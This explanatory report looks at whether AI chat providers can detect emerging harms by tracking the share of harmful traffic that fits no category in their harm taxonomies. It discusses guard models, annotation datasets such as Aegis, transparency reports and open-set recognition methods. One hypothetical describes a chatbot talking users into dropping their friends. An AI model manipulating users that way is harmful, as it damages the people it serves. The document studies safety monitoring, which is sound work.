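# Tracking the share of AI model traffic that fits no existing harm category

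## Harm taxonomies and the case for watching what falls outside them

Companies that run AI chat services sort harmful conversations using a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of defined categories such as hate, self-harm, fraud and weapons. The list reflects the harms its writers had in mind at the time, and people keep finding new uses for AI models after it is written. OpenAI concedes in its *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, that it "cannot predict all beneficial or abusive uses" of its technology.

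A taxonomy becomes stale when it lacks a category for a harm that is now occurring and needs its own response. An unplaced item is a conversation that a person or a model has judged harmful but that fits no named category. The unplaced share is the number of unplaced items divided by the number of all harmful items. If this share rises, the taxonomy may be stale. Direct measurements of the unplaced share in AI traffic are scarce, and much of the useful evidence comes from fields that used fixed lists long before chatbots, such as disease surveillance and psychiatric diagnosis.

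### From conversation to category

Labelling starts from a written policy, which at OpenAI means the Terms of Use and Usage Policies. When OpenAI learns of content that may break the rules, it first checks the content against those documents. If the content passes but somebody has alleged that it is illegal, OpenAI then checks it against the law.

No staff could read everything, so a guard model usually does the first pass, labeling prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents one that outside developers can use for free. For each text or image, it returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. A frame from a war film, for example, scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only violence is marked yes. The list has no "other" category. A harmful text that fits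 none of the thirteen definitions should therefore get low scores in every category, just as a harmless text should.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the company runs a set of classifiers side by side, each a version of its Claude model that detects one type of violation. The difficulty is much the same, since there is no classifier for a harm until someone builds one. Both companies also look for new abuse by other means. Anthropic's safeguards team searches for novel misuse as one of its tasks, and OpenAI employs human investigators, though the 2024 report describes them as monitoring particular services for particular categories of harm.

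Human reviewers work after the guard model or alongside it. At OpenAI, trained agents usually review by hand the violations that may lead to a user losing their account, and internal experts check the agents' work. The recorded category can differ from the one the reviewer chose. A user who reports content to OpenAI picks a reason, and a reviewer sometimes finds a different kind of violation. OpenAI then acts on the reviewer's category, but its published EU figures on such notices keep the user's, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

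### What a taxonomy looks like

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's twelve hazards into three groups.

| Group | What the group covers | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Can cause physical harm to users or the public | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
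| Nonphysical | Unlikely to cause physical harm, but may elicit crime or lead to other harm | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Harmful in some settings and harmless in others | Specialized advice (electoral, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

In this vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with its severity. The list classifies responses by their content and does not estimate how likely anyone is to get hurt.

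Each definition separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. In the suicide and self-harm category, a response may describe suicide, and it may even encourage smoking or extreme sports, because self-harm is not the aim of those activities. It may not enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. For specialized advice, annotators check whether the response carries a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct. Such precise definitions help different annotators reach the same verdict, as a benchmark requires.

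Harm taxonomies are less helpful for discovering harms they don't already cover. Ghosh and colleagues instruct annotators to judge only by the written policy, whatever their personal views, and to lean towards "benign" when a case is truly ambiguous. If an annotator reads a response that she thinks is plainly damaging but that fits none of the twelve definitions, she must mark it as nonviolating, so it is counted with the safe responses instead of being recorded as unplaced.

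MLCommons deliberately leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction, because the benchmark tests a single prompt and response. Other taxonomies have a related limit. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorts the category definitions of 17 safety taxonomies by what each one is about. The self-harm definitions of Llama Guard (Meta's guard model) and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety concern the text itself. OpenAI's category for speakers who express an intention to self-harm does concern the person's state. A user who grows more isolated over months of unobjectionable conversation would be hard to place under a definition about the text.

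### What the labels are for

The labels serve several purposes. OpenAI suggests that developers use its guard model to filter content, send items to human review or take action against accounts. OpenAI's own measures range from warnings to account termination, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The label can also determine whom the company notifies about a case. When an OpenAI moderator confirms that an upload is illegal child sexual abuse material, the company reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

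Testing also depends on the labels. AILuminate has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. It has no prompts for hazards that are not on its list, so a model can earn the top grade however badly it handles them. Public reports use the labels too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish content moderation figures by category. A missing category therefore leaves a gap in the filter, the tests and the public record, and normal operation may not reveal it.

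### The hypothesis

The case for watching the unplaced share rests on a causal chain:

1. A new kind of harm begins to appear in conversations with a model.
2. Labellers, human or machine, recognise the conversations as harmful but cannot place them in any named category.
3. The unplaced share rises.
4. Somebody notices the rise, reads the conversations and identifies the new harm before it has done serious damage.

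Tracking the share of traffic that fits no existing category doesn't require anyone to guess the new harm in advance. It also takes little extra work where traffic is already labelled. Other ways of catching new harms need a separate source of data. For instance, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit posts about AI harms, using a language model to merge concepts from the posts and arrange them in two levels, without starting from an expert list. This method can find themes that experts overlooked, but only after someone has noticed a harm and written about it, whereas the traffic itself might show the harm sooner.

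A harm can go unnoticed at every step. It may occur in conversations that nobody labels, or be visible only across many conversations that each look harmless. Labellers may not see it as harmful, like the annotator bound to the twelve definitions, or they may have no catch-all label for it. Some systems do provide one. For example, *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, has fourteen categories and lets its labelling model answer "other" when an issue fits none of them neatly.

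Even with such a label available, people and models may assign a new harm to the nearest named category. This is forced fit, and it leaves the harm out of the unplaced share. For example, if a chatbot talks users into dropping their friends, a hurried labeller could well file the conversations under nonviolent crimes, because AILuminate lists psychological abuse as an example there.

Because the share is a fraction, it can also fall while a new harm is growing. If unplaced items double from 20 to 40 while all harmful items go from 1,000 to 4,000, the share falls from 2% to 1%. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to new harms, such as a change of guard model or a badly worded instruction to reviewers. A rise is useful as a warning only if someone looks into it promptly.

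### Base rates and errors

Judging whether such a count could work requires four terms. The base rate is the fraction of all traffic that is actually of the kind being counted. Sensitivity is the fraction of true cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of non-cases that it flags. An audit sample is a random sample of traffic that people, or a stronger model, label carefully to check the routine labels.

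*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems that screen prompts and responses. In detecting harmful prompts, the small general-purpose model Ministral 3B, one of the leading group, had a sensitivity of 92.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. If 1% of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a detector with those error rates would catch 929 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and miss 71. It would also flag 1,683 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the 2,612 flagged conversations would be harmless.

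False alarms can inflate the unplaced share, because a conversation that isn't harmful fits no harm category well. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 harmful conversations belong to a new kind of harm. If reviewers let through just 5% of the false alarms and file them under "other", they add 84 spurious items, about four times as many as the real ones.

Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard model, did better in the same tests, with 94.9% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.0%. But the test had only 300 harmless prompts, so the result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 1%, which would mean about 990 false alarms in the example. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases and did not test on real deployment traffic. More importantly, every harmful prompt in their test belonged to one of eleven named categories, and a detector may do much worse on a harm that nobody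 had thought of.

An audit sample doesn't rely on the detector, but it would still contain few harmful conversations because they are rare. A random sample of 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones, and about two times in three it would contain none of the new kind. Existing checks resemble audits, but they are designed to measure how accurate the labels are. AILuminate supplements its automatic evaluator with human ratings of a small percentage of responses, and human raters at OpenAI periodically review the output of its classifiers.

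### Whether any developer publishes the share

No AI developer is known to publish the share of its traffic that fits no existing harm category. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose public reporting is most relevant here, do not give this figure on their transparency pages.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. It does not break the bans down by harm category, and the grounds for a ban include breaches of the terms of service and of regional restrictions. Only child safety is reported in more detail. One line in that section, with 193 reports, has "other" in its name, but Anthropic defines it as grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor, so the reports cover named kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page likewise gives totals for government requests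 and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, and links to the company's EU reports.

Those EU reports come closest. The European Commission has introduced a standard template, with common categories and keywords, so that readers can compare moderation across services. One keyword is KEYWORD_OTHER. For example, in the copy that DuckDuckGo (2026) filled in for its VPN service, the animal welfare category lists animal harm, the unlawful sale of animals, and KEYWORD_OTHER, which is described as "Not captured by any other sub-category". OpenAI's report for 2025 also uses the keyword, and the counts are in the spreadsheets that accompany its cover letter.

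Even a complete set of these counts would not give the share of traffic that fits no harm category. An item under KEYWORD_OTHER in that part of the template already has a main category and lacks only a subcategory. OpenAI also adds a note on what each such row contains, so an item can be missing from the EU's list and still fit a category in OpenAI's own. In that case, the item is left over because the two taxonomies differ. Anthropic remarks that the template "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The counts also use a different unit, because OpenAI reports each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content.

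The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in a notice of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The notice does not mention any duty to report harms that fit no category.

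## Deciding what counts as outside the taxonomy

Before publishing the figure, a developer would have to decide what to count and what to divide it by. "The share of traffic that fits no harm category" could mean any of three percentages, one of which does not change when a new harm appears.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 10,000 are harmful, and 500 of the harmful ones fit no named category. The next month a new harm spreads, and the number of harmful conversations that fit no named category doubles to 1,000. Total traffic stays the same, as does the number of harmful conversations that fit a named category, at 9,500.

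| Quantity | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Uncategorised traffic: conversations with no named harm category, out of all conversations | 990,500 of 1,000,000 (99.05%) | 990,500 of 1,000,000 (99.05%) |
| Unplaced traffic: unplaced items, out of all conversations | 500 of 1,000,000 (0.05%) | 1,000 of 1,000,000 (0.10%) |
| Unplaced share: unplaced items, out of all harmful conversations | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 1,000 of 10,500 (about 9.5%) |

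The share of traffic that fits no harm category is useless as a warning of new harms. This traffic is almost entirely harmless requests, such as for recipes or help with code, and a harmful conversation that fits no category is counted in the same way. If total traffic is fixed, the share changes only when the amount of traffic in the existing harm categories changes. For example, if 1,000 fewer people asked for help with fraud, the uncategorised share would rise to 99.15%, even though no new harm had appeared.

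Unplaced traffic doubles along with the unplaced items, but it also depends on the amount of harmless traffic. Another million harmless conversations in the second month would bring it back to 0.05%. Harmless traffic doesn't affect the unplaced share, but growth in known harms can still lower it. A developer could avoid choosing between these measures by publishing the counts of all conversations, harmful ones and unplaced ones, so that readers could calculate each measure themselves.

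The share also depends on whether conversations or labels are counted, because many conversations break several rules at once. In GuardZoo, a benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 35% of the 16,423 unsafe samples fall into two or more of its 15 categories. If 35% of the 9,500 placed items in the example carried a second label, there would be 12,825 named labels and 500 unplaced items, so counting labels would give an unplaced share of 3.8% instead of 5%. Counting each conversation once avoids this, but still misses a conversation that combines fraud with some harm nobody has named, unless labellers can choose "other" alongside a named category.

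### Asking about harm before asking about fit

Labellers can produce these counts only if they first decide whether a conversation is harmful and then, if it is, whether it fits a named category. A labeller who starts from the list and finds no match can easily conclude that the conversation is harmless.

Some labelling schemes have separate fields for safety and category, but both fields record only whether content fits the taxonomy. LlavaGuard is a guard model for images, and *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reproduces a prompt for it. The model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" and then choose a category, or "NA: None applying". But the prompt defines "unsafe" as violating the listed policy, so no image can correctly be both "unsafe" and "NA". A disturbing image of an unlisted kind should be labelled "safe" and "NA", as a photograph of a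 teapot would be. *LlavaGuard* (2024) describes an audit of the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a dataset widely used to train image classifiers. In an audit like that, the rate of "NA" answers would correspond to the 99.05%.

The harm question therefore needs a definition of harm that doesn't refer to the taxonomy. If "harmful" means "matches a category", the unplaced share is zero by definition, however outdated the taxonomy is. A usable definition would describe what happens to people. For example, a conversation could count as harmful if it causes, enables or reveals serious harm to somebody and the provider ought to respond. A labeller can apply this definition before seeing any categories.

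The wording of the definition determines whether some conversations count as outside the taxonomy. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* gives the example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The chatbot helps with the homework, and nothing in its reply is objectionable. None of the 174 categories in the 17 taxonomies covers a user who discloses that another person is hurting them. The conversation counts as an unplaced item if the definition includes harm that a conversation "reveals", but as harmless if it includes only harm that a conversation "causes or enables".

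The same paper suggests that models may misjudge whether a conversation is harmful in the cases that matter here. Its authors wrote five short scenarios and tried each on six consumer chatbots. When a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, all six recognised the harm and refused. When the child mentioned her own injury in passing during homework, no reply reached the same level on the authors' four-point scale. They conclude that recognition depends on whether a message resembles something safety systems already screen for. Thirty replies are a small sample, and the chatbots were answering users, not labelling conversations. But a labelling model with the same weakness would miss new harms before checking whether they fit an existing category.

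A good argument against an open definition is that people will disagree about it. "Serious harm" leaves far more to judgement than the written policy that binds MLCommons's annotators, so a change of reviewers alone could shift the unplaced share. One answer is to keep the strict category labels for testing and enforcement and record the judgement of harm separately. In the *Calling the Bluff* (2026) dataset, each dialogue has one of five categories and an independent yes-or-no label for harmfulness, so a harmless chat about gambling stays in the gambling category. However, the dataset's catch-all category, "Other Illegal", is a poor fit for a new harm that breaks no law.

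### Aegis: annotators with an "Other" label

NVIDIA has published two datasets for which human annotators could say that a harm was missing from the taxonomy. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes the original, which has about 26,000 exchanges between people and a language model. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) extends it to 34,248 samples. People labelled 29,048 of these, and the other 5,200 are prompts that the researchers paired with refusals written by a model.

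Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories: hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, threats, harassment, profanity, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, controlled substances, privacy, and criminal planning or confessions. It also has an "Other" label for unsafe content that fits none of the 12, and a "Needs Caution" label for content that may or may not be unsafe. Annotators who chose "Other" then picked from a set of possible extra hazards or described the hazard in their own words, with an explanation.

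The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorized advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy theories
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademarks and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

This is direct evidence that a catch-all label with free text can reveal gaps in a taxonomy, but weaker evidence that the method would catch an emerging harm. Malware and plagiarism were familiar long before 2024 and were missing only from this list. The instructions also pointed annotators to examples of what "Other" might contain, so they did not find all nine unaided.

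In the 2024 dataset, annotators chose "Other" for 132 of the 12,587 labels that mark content as unsafe, or about 1%. If those 132 cover all nine of that version's extra categories, each category had fewer than 15 cases on average. The 2025 paper gives category frequencies only in charts, after the researchers had turned the free text into finer categories. One chart omits every category with fewer than 150 examples, which would have excluded the 132 as well.

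A figure of 1% could mean that the twelve categories covered nearly everything, or that annotators forced unfamiliar harms into them. We can't tell which from the counts, but annotators had plenty of room to force a fit. The largest category, criminal planning, had 2,979 labels, nearly a quarter of the unsafe total. Its definition begins with "miscellaneous statements" that could help people commit crimes, and its examples for the guard model include financial crime. An annotator could reasonably have labeled a scam as criminal planning, or as fraud under "Other". The 1% is also weak evidence about live traffic, because the prompts came from existing research data on harmful requests.

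### How the labelling procedure can lose a new harm

The Aegis instructions include the two-question rule but do not require annotators to follow it. They tell annotators to label text "Safe" if it is not toxic, to use the categories if it is, and to choose "Other" if it is toxic but no category applies. A later step lets annotators either decide on "Safe" first or reach it by elimination. An annotator working by elimination could compare a text with the twelve categories, find no match and choose "Safe" without considering "Other".

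New harms can also end up under "Needs Caution". Annotators were to use this label both when they could not tell whether a text was toxic and when they were unsure which label it should have, so the label does not separate the two cases. In Aegis 2.0, it was the majority verdict for 3,840 items, compared with 15,012 for unsafe. If a tenth of the 3,840 were harmful but fit no category, those 384 items would make up about 2.5% of all harmful items. The researchers counted all 3,840 as safe in their experiments.

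Each item had at least three annotations from a team of 12 annotators, who agreed about 74% of the time. Both papers report the 74% figure and the same total of 86,736 annotations, so it is probably one measurement reported twice. Neither paper reports agreement on "Other" separately, although the unplaced share depends on it.

Combining annotations can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose that each of three annotators has a 30% chance of recognising that a new harm fits no category, and otherwise picks the same nearest one. A majority will choose "Other" for only about 22% of such items, but at least one annotator will for about 66%. A developer looking for gaps in its taxonomy should therefore keep the individual votes. The 2025 paper charts both how many examples received each label from at least one annotator and each unsafe example's most frequent category.

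A guard model may lack a catch-all label even when the human annotators who labeled its training data had one. The prompts for the first Aegis guard models have no "Other" category. In one prompt, "Needs Caution" covers text that is toxic or unethical or that "goes against social norms", so it includes harmful text that fits no other category as well as doubtful cases. NVIDIA trained one version of the model to treat that label as unsafe and another to treat it as safe. With the more permissive version, a harmful conversation that annotators had labeled "Other" could be counted as safe.

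The Aegis 2.0 prompts do include "Other", but what falls under it depends on which version of the prompt is used. The short version lists the 12 core categories, and the long version adds nine finer ones. A request for malware is therefore "Other" under the short list and "Malware" under the long one, so the share of traffic that fits no category can't be interpreted without knowing which list was used.

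Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the longer list makes the model better at telling safe from unsafe content. They measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the fraction of flagged items that are truly harmful. The average score over four tests rose from 0.787 with the short list to 0.803 with the long one. But after the researchers added the refusals to the training data, the short list was slightly ahead, at 0.813 against 0.808. Naming the nine categories has a clearer benefit for routing and record-keeping than for detection.

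### Forced fit in guard models

If a list has no catch-all, a guard model must either call a new harm safe or put it in the nearest category. Llama Guard's 14 categories, which run from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters, have no "other". Choosing the nearest category can lead to the wrong response. Llama Guard lists child abuse among the violence that a model's reply must not encourage. If it flagged the child's message about her arm for that reason, the system would usually block or refuse the message, when the child needed somebody to ask what had happened.

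Some taxonomies have a catch-all under another name. In the dataset behind *SentGuard* (2026), one of eight categories is "Unethical Acts", which runs from hate speech to defamation and ends with any other behaviour that people consider unethical. Nearly every new harm would fit there, so the unplaced share would stay close to zero, and the developer would have to watch for growth or change inside that category instead. The dataset usefully separates out doubtful cases by marking them "uncertain" and leaving their category empty. The taxonomy in *Opir* (2026) has 996 labels on three levels, but it still combines the two kinds of case in one top-level category, "other or uncertain". A rise in that category could mean a new harm or just a run of ambiguous conversations.

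The rule for turning scores into labels can also put a prompt in a category it doesn't fit. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that gives each harm category its own probability and assigns every category that reaches 0.5. If none does, the model assigns the label with the highest score, which can be "benign". If a new kind of harmful prompt scored 0.31 for fraud, 0.28 for benign and less for everything else, the model would label it fraud. An "other" label would help only if it scored higher than fraud.

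In GLiGuard, any harm category marks a prompt as unsafe, even if the model's separate safety verdict is "safe". The opposite combination, an "unsafe" verdict with a "benign" category, is more informative. The prompt remains unsafe but has no harm category, so it is in effect an unplaced item. A developer could log these cases without extra work, though some of them would be errors.

Letting the operator edit the list does not solve the problem either, because someone still has to name the new categories first. According to NVIDIA's documentation, one of its guard models takes category names from the prompt, and these may include hazards the company did not train it on. This can work well. When the Aegis researchers gave their model four new categories this way, including legal and medical advice, its F1 scores on synthetic test prompts were between 0.70 and 0.90.

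*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured forced fit by removing a random half of the categories from each of several taxonomies and asking models whether an unsafe item fitted any category that was left. Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores between 0.15 and 0.43, and GPT-4o mini between 0.32 and 0.57. The researchers report that both models tended to force items into the remaining categories. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Gemini's F1 score for noticing a missing category was 0.28, even though it chose the right category 88% of the time when given the full list. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

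Yu and colleagues trained their own model, ProGuard, to judge whether content is unsafe, then either pick a category or write a name for one that is missing. During training they removed categories at random, and the model earned no credit for categorisation if it was wrong about whether anything fitted. The larger version had F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.68. That is well above the general models, but answering "nothing fits" every time would give 0.67 if half of the test items belonged to removed categories and the score measures how well a model spots them.

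The unplaced share can still serve as a warning despite forced fit. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that labellers recognise only 30% of unplaced items and force the rest into named categories. The measured share is then 1.5% in the first month and 2.9% in the second, which is far too low in both months but still nearly doubles. The warning fails if a new harm resembles an old one so closely that labellers force all 500 of the additional items into named categories. The measured share would then slip from 1.5% to 1.4% while the true share rose from 5% to 9.5%.

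## Detecting items that belong to no known category

A classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. Computer vision researchers were working on this problem, called forced fit, long before chatbots had guard models. In their field, open-set recognition, a classifier must sort inputs into the classes it was trained on and reject inputs that belong to none of them. Images suit this work because researchers can leave some classes out of training and then check whether the model rejects images from those classes.

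*Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) compares open-set recognition with two related fields. Novelty detection identifies new items but does not sort familiar ones into categories. Out-of-distribution detection usually takes its unknown inputs from a different dataset. The methods overlap heavily, so results from one field are often relevant to the others.

### Open space

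Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the first formal definition of the problem. In their example, a classifier learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a flat boundary between the training images. Everything on one side of the boundary then counts as a dog, however little it resembles any dog in the training set, so a raccoon can become a dog. They call the region far from the training data open space, and they measure the danger of labelling it with the open-space risk:

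$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is a numerical description of an input, and f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S_O is a large region that contains both the open space and the training examples of the class. The ratio is therefore the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. If the classifier labels a region of volume 10 as "dog", and only 2 of that is near real examples, the risk is 0.8.

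A classifier could reduce this risk, R_O, to zero by never recognising anything. Scheirer and colleagues therefore add the empirical risk R_E, which measures errors on the training data. They define open-set recognition as finding the function f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where λ sets the balance between the two risks. Harm categories involve the same trade-off. A broad "fraud" category catches unusual scams but also includes harms that are not fraud. A narrow one excludes those harms but misses the unusual scams.

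The definition does not specify what distance counts as "far". Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, point out that the original method has no procedure for measuring distance from the training data. Much of the later work adds such a procedure.

### Thresholds on a classifier's scores

Most neural classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the raw score for each class (its logit) into a probability. With N classes and raw scores v₁ to v_N, the probability of class j is

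$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i}}$$

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, which leaves none for an unlisted class. One of the known classes therefore always ranks highest.

The simplest remedy is to reject an input when its largest probability falls below a threshold. Suppose a guard model has three categories and a threshold of 0.7.

| Prompt | Raw scores (fraud, hate, self-harm) | Largest probability | Outcome |
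|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary scam | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | Labelled fraud |
| A new harm unlike the three categories | 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.47 | Rejected as unknown |
| A new harm that resembles fraud | 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.93 | Labelled fraud |
| A hateful message urging self-harm | 0, 4, 4 | 0.50 | Rejected as unknown |

The threshold correctly flags the second prompt. The exponentials of its three scores are 2.72, 1.82 and 1.22, which add up to 5.76, so its highest probability is 2.72 divided by 5.76, or 0.47. The third prompt goes unflagged because it shares features with fraud. The fourth is a false alarm because two known categories apply to it, and neither can get much more than half of the probability.

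*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes thresholding as a way to reject uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey by Boult and colleagues, makes the same point and adds that a classifier can be confident about unknown inputs. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain why this happens in classifiers that draw a boundary between classes. Confidence is lowest near the boundary and grows with distance from it. If one of the classes is fraud, an unknown input far from the boundary on the fraud side is labeled fraud with very high confidence.

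Using the largest raw score instead of the largest probability solves part of the problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards information about how strongly an input activates any class. With a cut-off of 2 on the raw scores, the hateful message passes with a 4 and the second prompt still fails with a 1, but the harm that resembles fraud also passes, with a 3.5.

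Some guard models, such as GLiGuard, avoid the constraint by giving each category its own probability. All the probabilities can then be low at once, but they are just as low for a harmless request.

### Distance to class centres, and OpenMax

Another approach looks at where an input lies in relation to the training data. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its features, before it computes the scores. Averaging the features of the training examples in a class gives that class a centre, and an input far from every centre is probably unknown. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which in squared form is

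$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

where e(x) is the feature vector of the input, μ_c is the centre of class c and Σ describes how the known data vary. A given gap counts for more in a direction in which the known examples hardly differ from one another.

Bendale and Boult combined distances with scores in OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax step:

1. For each class, take the training examples that the network classified correctly and average their vectors of raw scores. The average serves as the centre of the class.
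2. Measure how far those examples lie from the centre, and fit a Weibull distribution (a curve often used for extreme values) to the largest distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that an input is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new input, take the highest-scoring classes and reduce each score according to its outlier probability, with smaller adjustments for lower-ranked classes.
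4. Add up everything removed from those scores and give the total to an extra class called "unknown".
5. Compute probabilities over the known classes and "unknown" together. Reject the input if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The prompt that resembled fraud had scores of 3.5, 0.5 and 0. Suppose, for simplicity, that OpenMax adjusts only the top class and gives the prompt an outlier probability of 0.8 for fraud. It then moves 80% of the fraud score, or 2.8, to "unknown", which leaves fraud with 0.7. After the last step, "unknown" has a probability of 0.78 and fraud 0.10. OpenMax now rejects the prompt, but only because it lay far from the centre of the fraud examples.

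Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 came from the 1,000 classes the network was trained on, 15,000 came from 360 classes it had never seen, and 15,000 were synthetic images designed to fool it. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax with no threshold. It failed on some images from unseen classes that closely resembled known ones. For example, a shark species that was not in the training classes produces much the same pattern of scores as one that was.

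### Measuring how well a detector rejects unknowns

A threshold that catches more unknowns also tends to raise more false alarms, so researchers usually compare detectors across all thresholds. They plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes and report the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unknown input a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

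The table of prompts has two known harms and two new ones, which gives four pairs of one known and one new harm. The largest probability ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The largest raw score ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1, even though the cut-off of 2 missed one of the new harms. A cut-off of 3.75 would have caught it. A high AUROC therefore means that a good threshold exists, but finding it may require examples of harms that nobody has seen yet.

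Another common figure is the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unknown inputs, then measure what share of known inputs it also flags. Papers often define it the other way round. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024), for instance, sets the threshold so that 95% of *known* inputs pass.

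A detector with a seemingly good AUROC can still have a very high false-positive rate. If the scores of known and unknown inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 68% at 95% sensitivity. In the earlier example of 9,500 placed and 500 unplaced conversations, such a detector would flag 475 unplaced conversations and about 6,400 placed ones. Only 7% of the flagged conversations would be unplaced, compared with 5% of the whole set. A developer can correct the count for known error rates, but reviewers looking for the new harm would still have to read the false alarms.

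### Better classifiers, and unknowns that resemble known classes

By 2021, researchers had proposed many elaborate methods for rejecting images that belong to no known class. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether a better ordinary classifier would do as well. They trained several kinds of classifier on standard image datasets with some classes held out, and found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC for rejecting the held-out ones.

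They then improved a plain classifier by training it for longer, varying the training images more and softening the training labels slightly. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. Using raw scores instead of probabilities raised it to 83.0%. The best of the elaborate methods had previously reached 79.3%.

The result is encouraging for guard models, because work on sorting known harms might also help them reject new ones. But the gains were hard to reproduce. Brignac and Mahalanobis got only 62.9% on TinyImageNet when they ran the same approach with a different network. The correlation was also weaker across different kinds of network on the much larger ImageNet dataset, at 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

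Vaze and colleagues also found that unseen categories are harder to detect when they resemble known ones. They sorted unseen bird species by how many labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, they shared with species in the training set. The AUROC of the raw-score method was 88.3% for the least similar species and 79.3% for the more similar ones. For aircraft, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. One new harm that resembles fraud may therefore be harder to detect than ten new harms unlike any existing category.

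These image results are now mostly of historical interest, but similar classes are still difficult to separate. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, trace the difficulty to overlap between the features of known and unknown classes. A confidence threshold fails because the classifier is confident about the overlapping inputs, and a distance threshold fails because those inputs lie close to the centre of a known class. Their method first makes small random changes to the classifier's parameters and measures how much its predictions change. They found that this measure separated known from unknown inputs less well when the classes overlapped, so they trained two further classifiers for the doubtful cases.

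Failing to recognise a new kind of conversation matters when it resembles a known category but needs a different response, as with the child's remark about her injured arm. Labelling a new kind of scam as fraud does no damage if the fraud team can handle it in the usual way.

### Theoretical limits and replies

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues studied when enough training data from the known classes guarantees that an algorithm will come close to the best available detector, whatever the unknown inputs are. They proved that no algorithm can meet this standard in several settings, including some in which known and unknown classes overlap.

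Some messages read exactly the same whether they come from an ordinary scam or a new kind of harm. The best rule labels all such messages fraud if the new harm is rare, and assigns them to no known category if it is common. Training examples of fraud contain no information about how common the new harm is.
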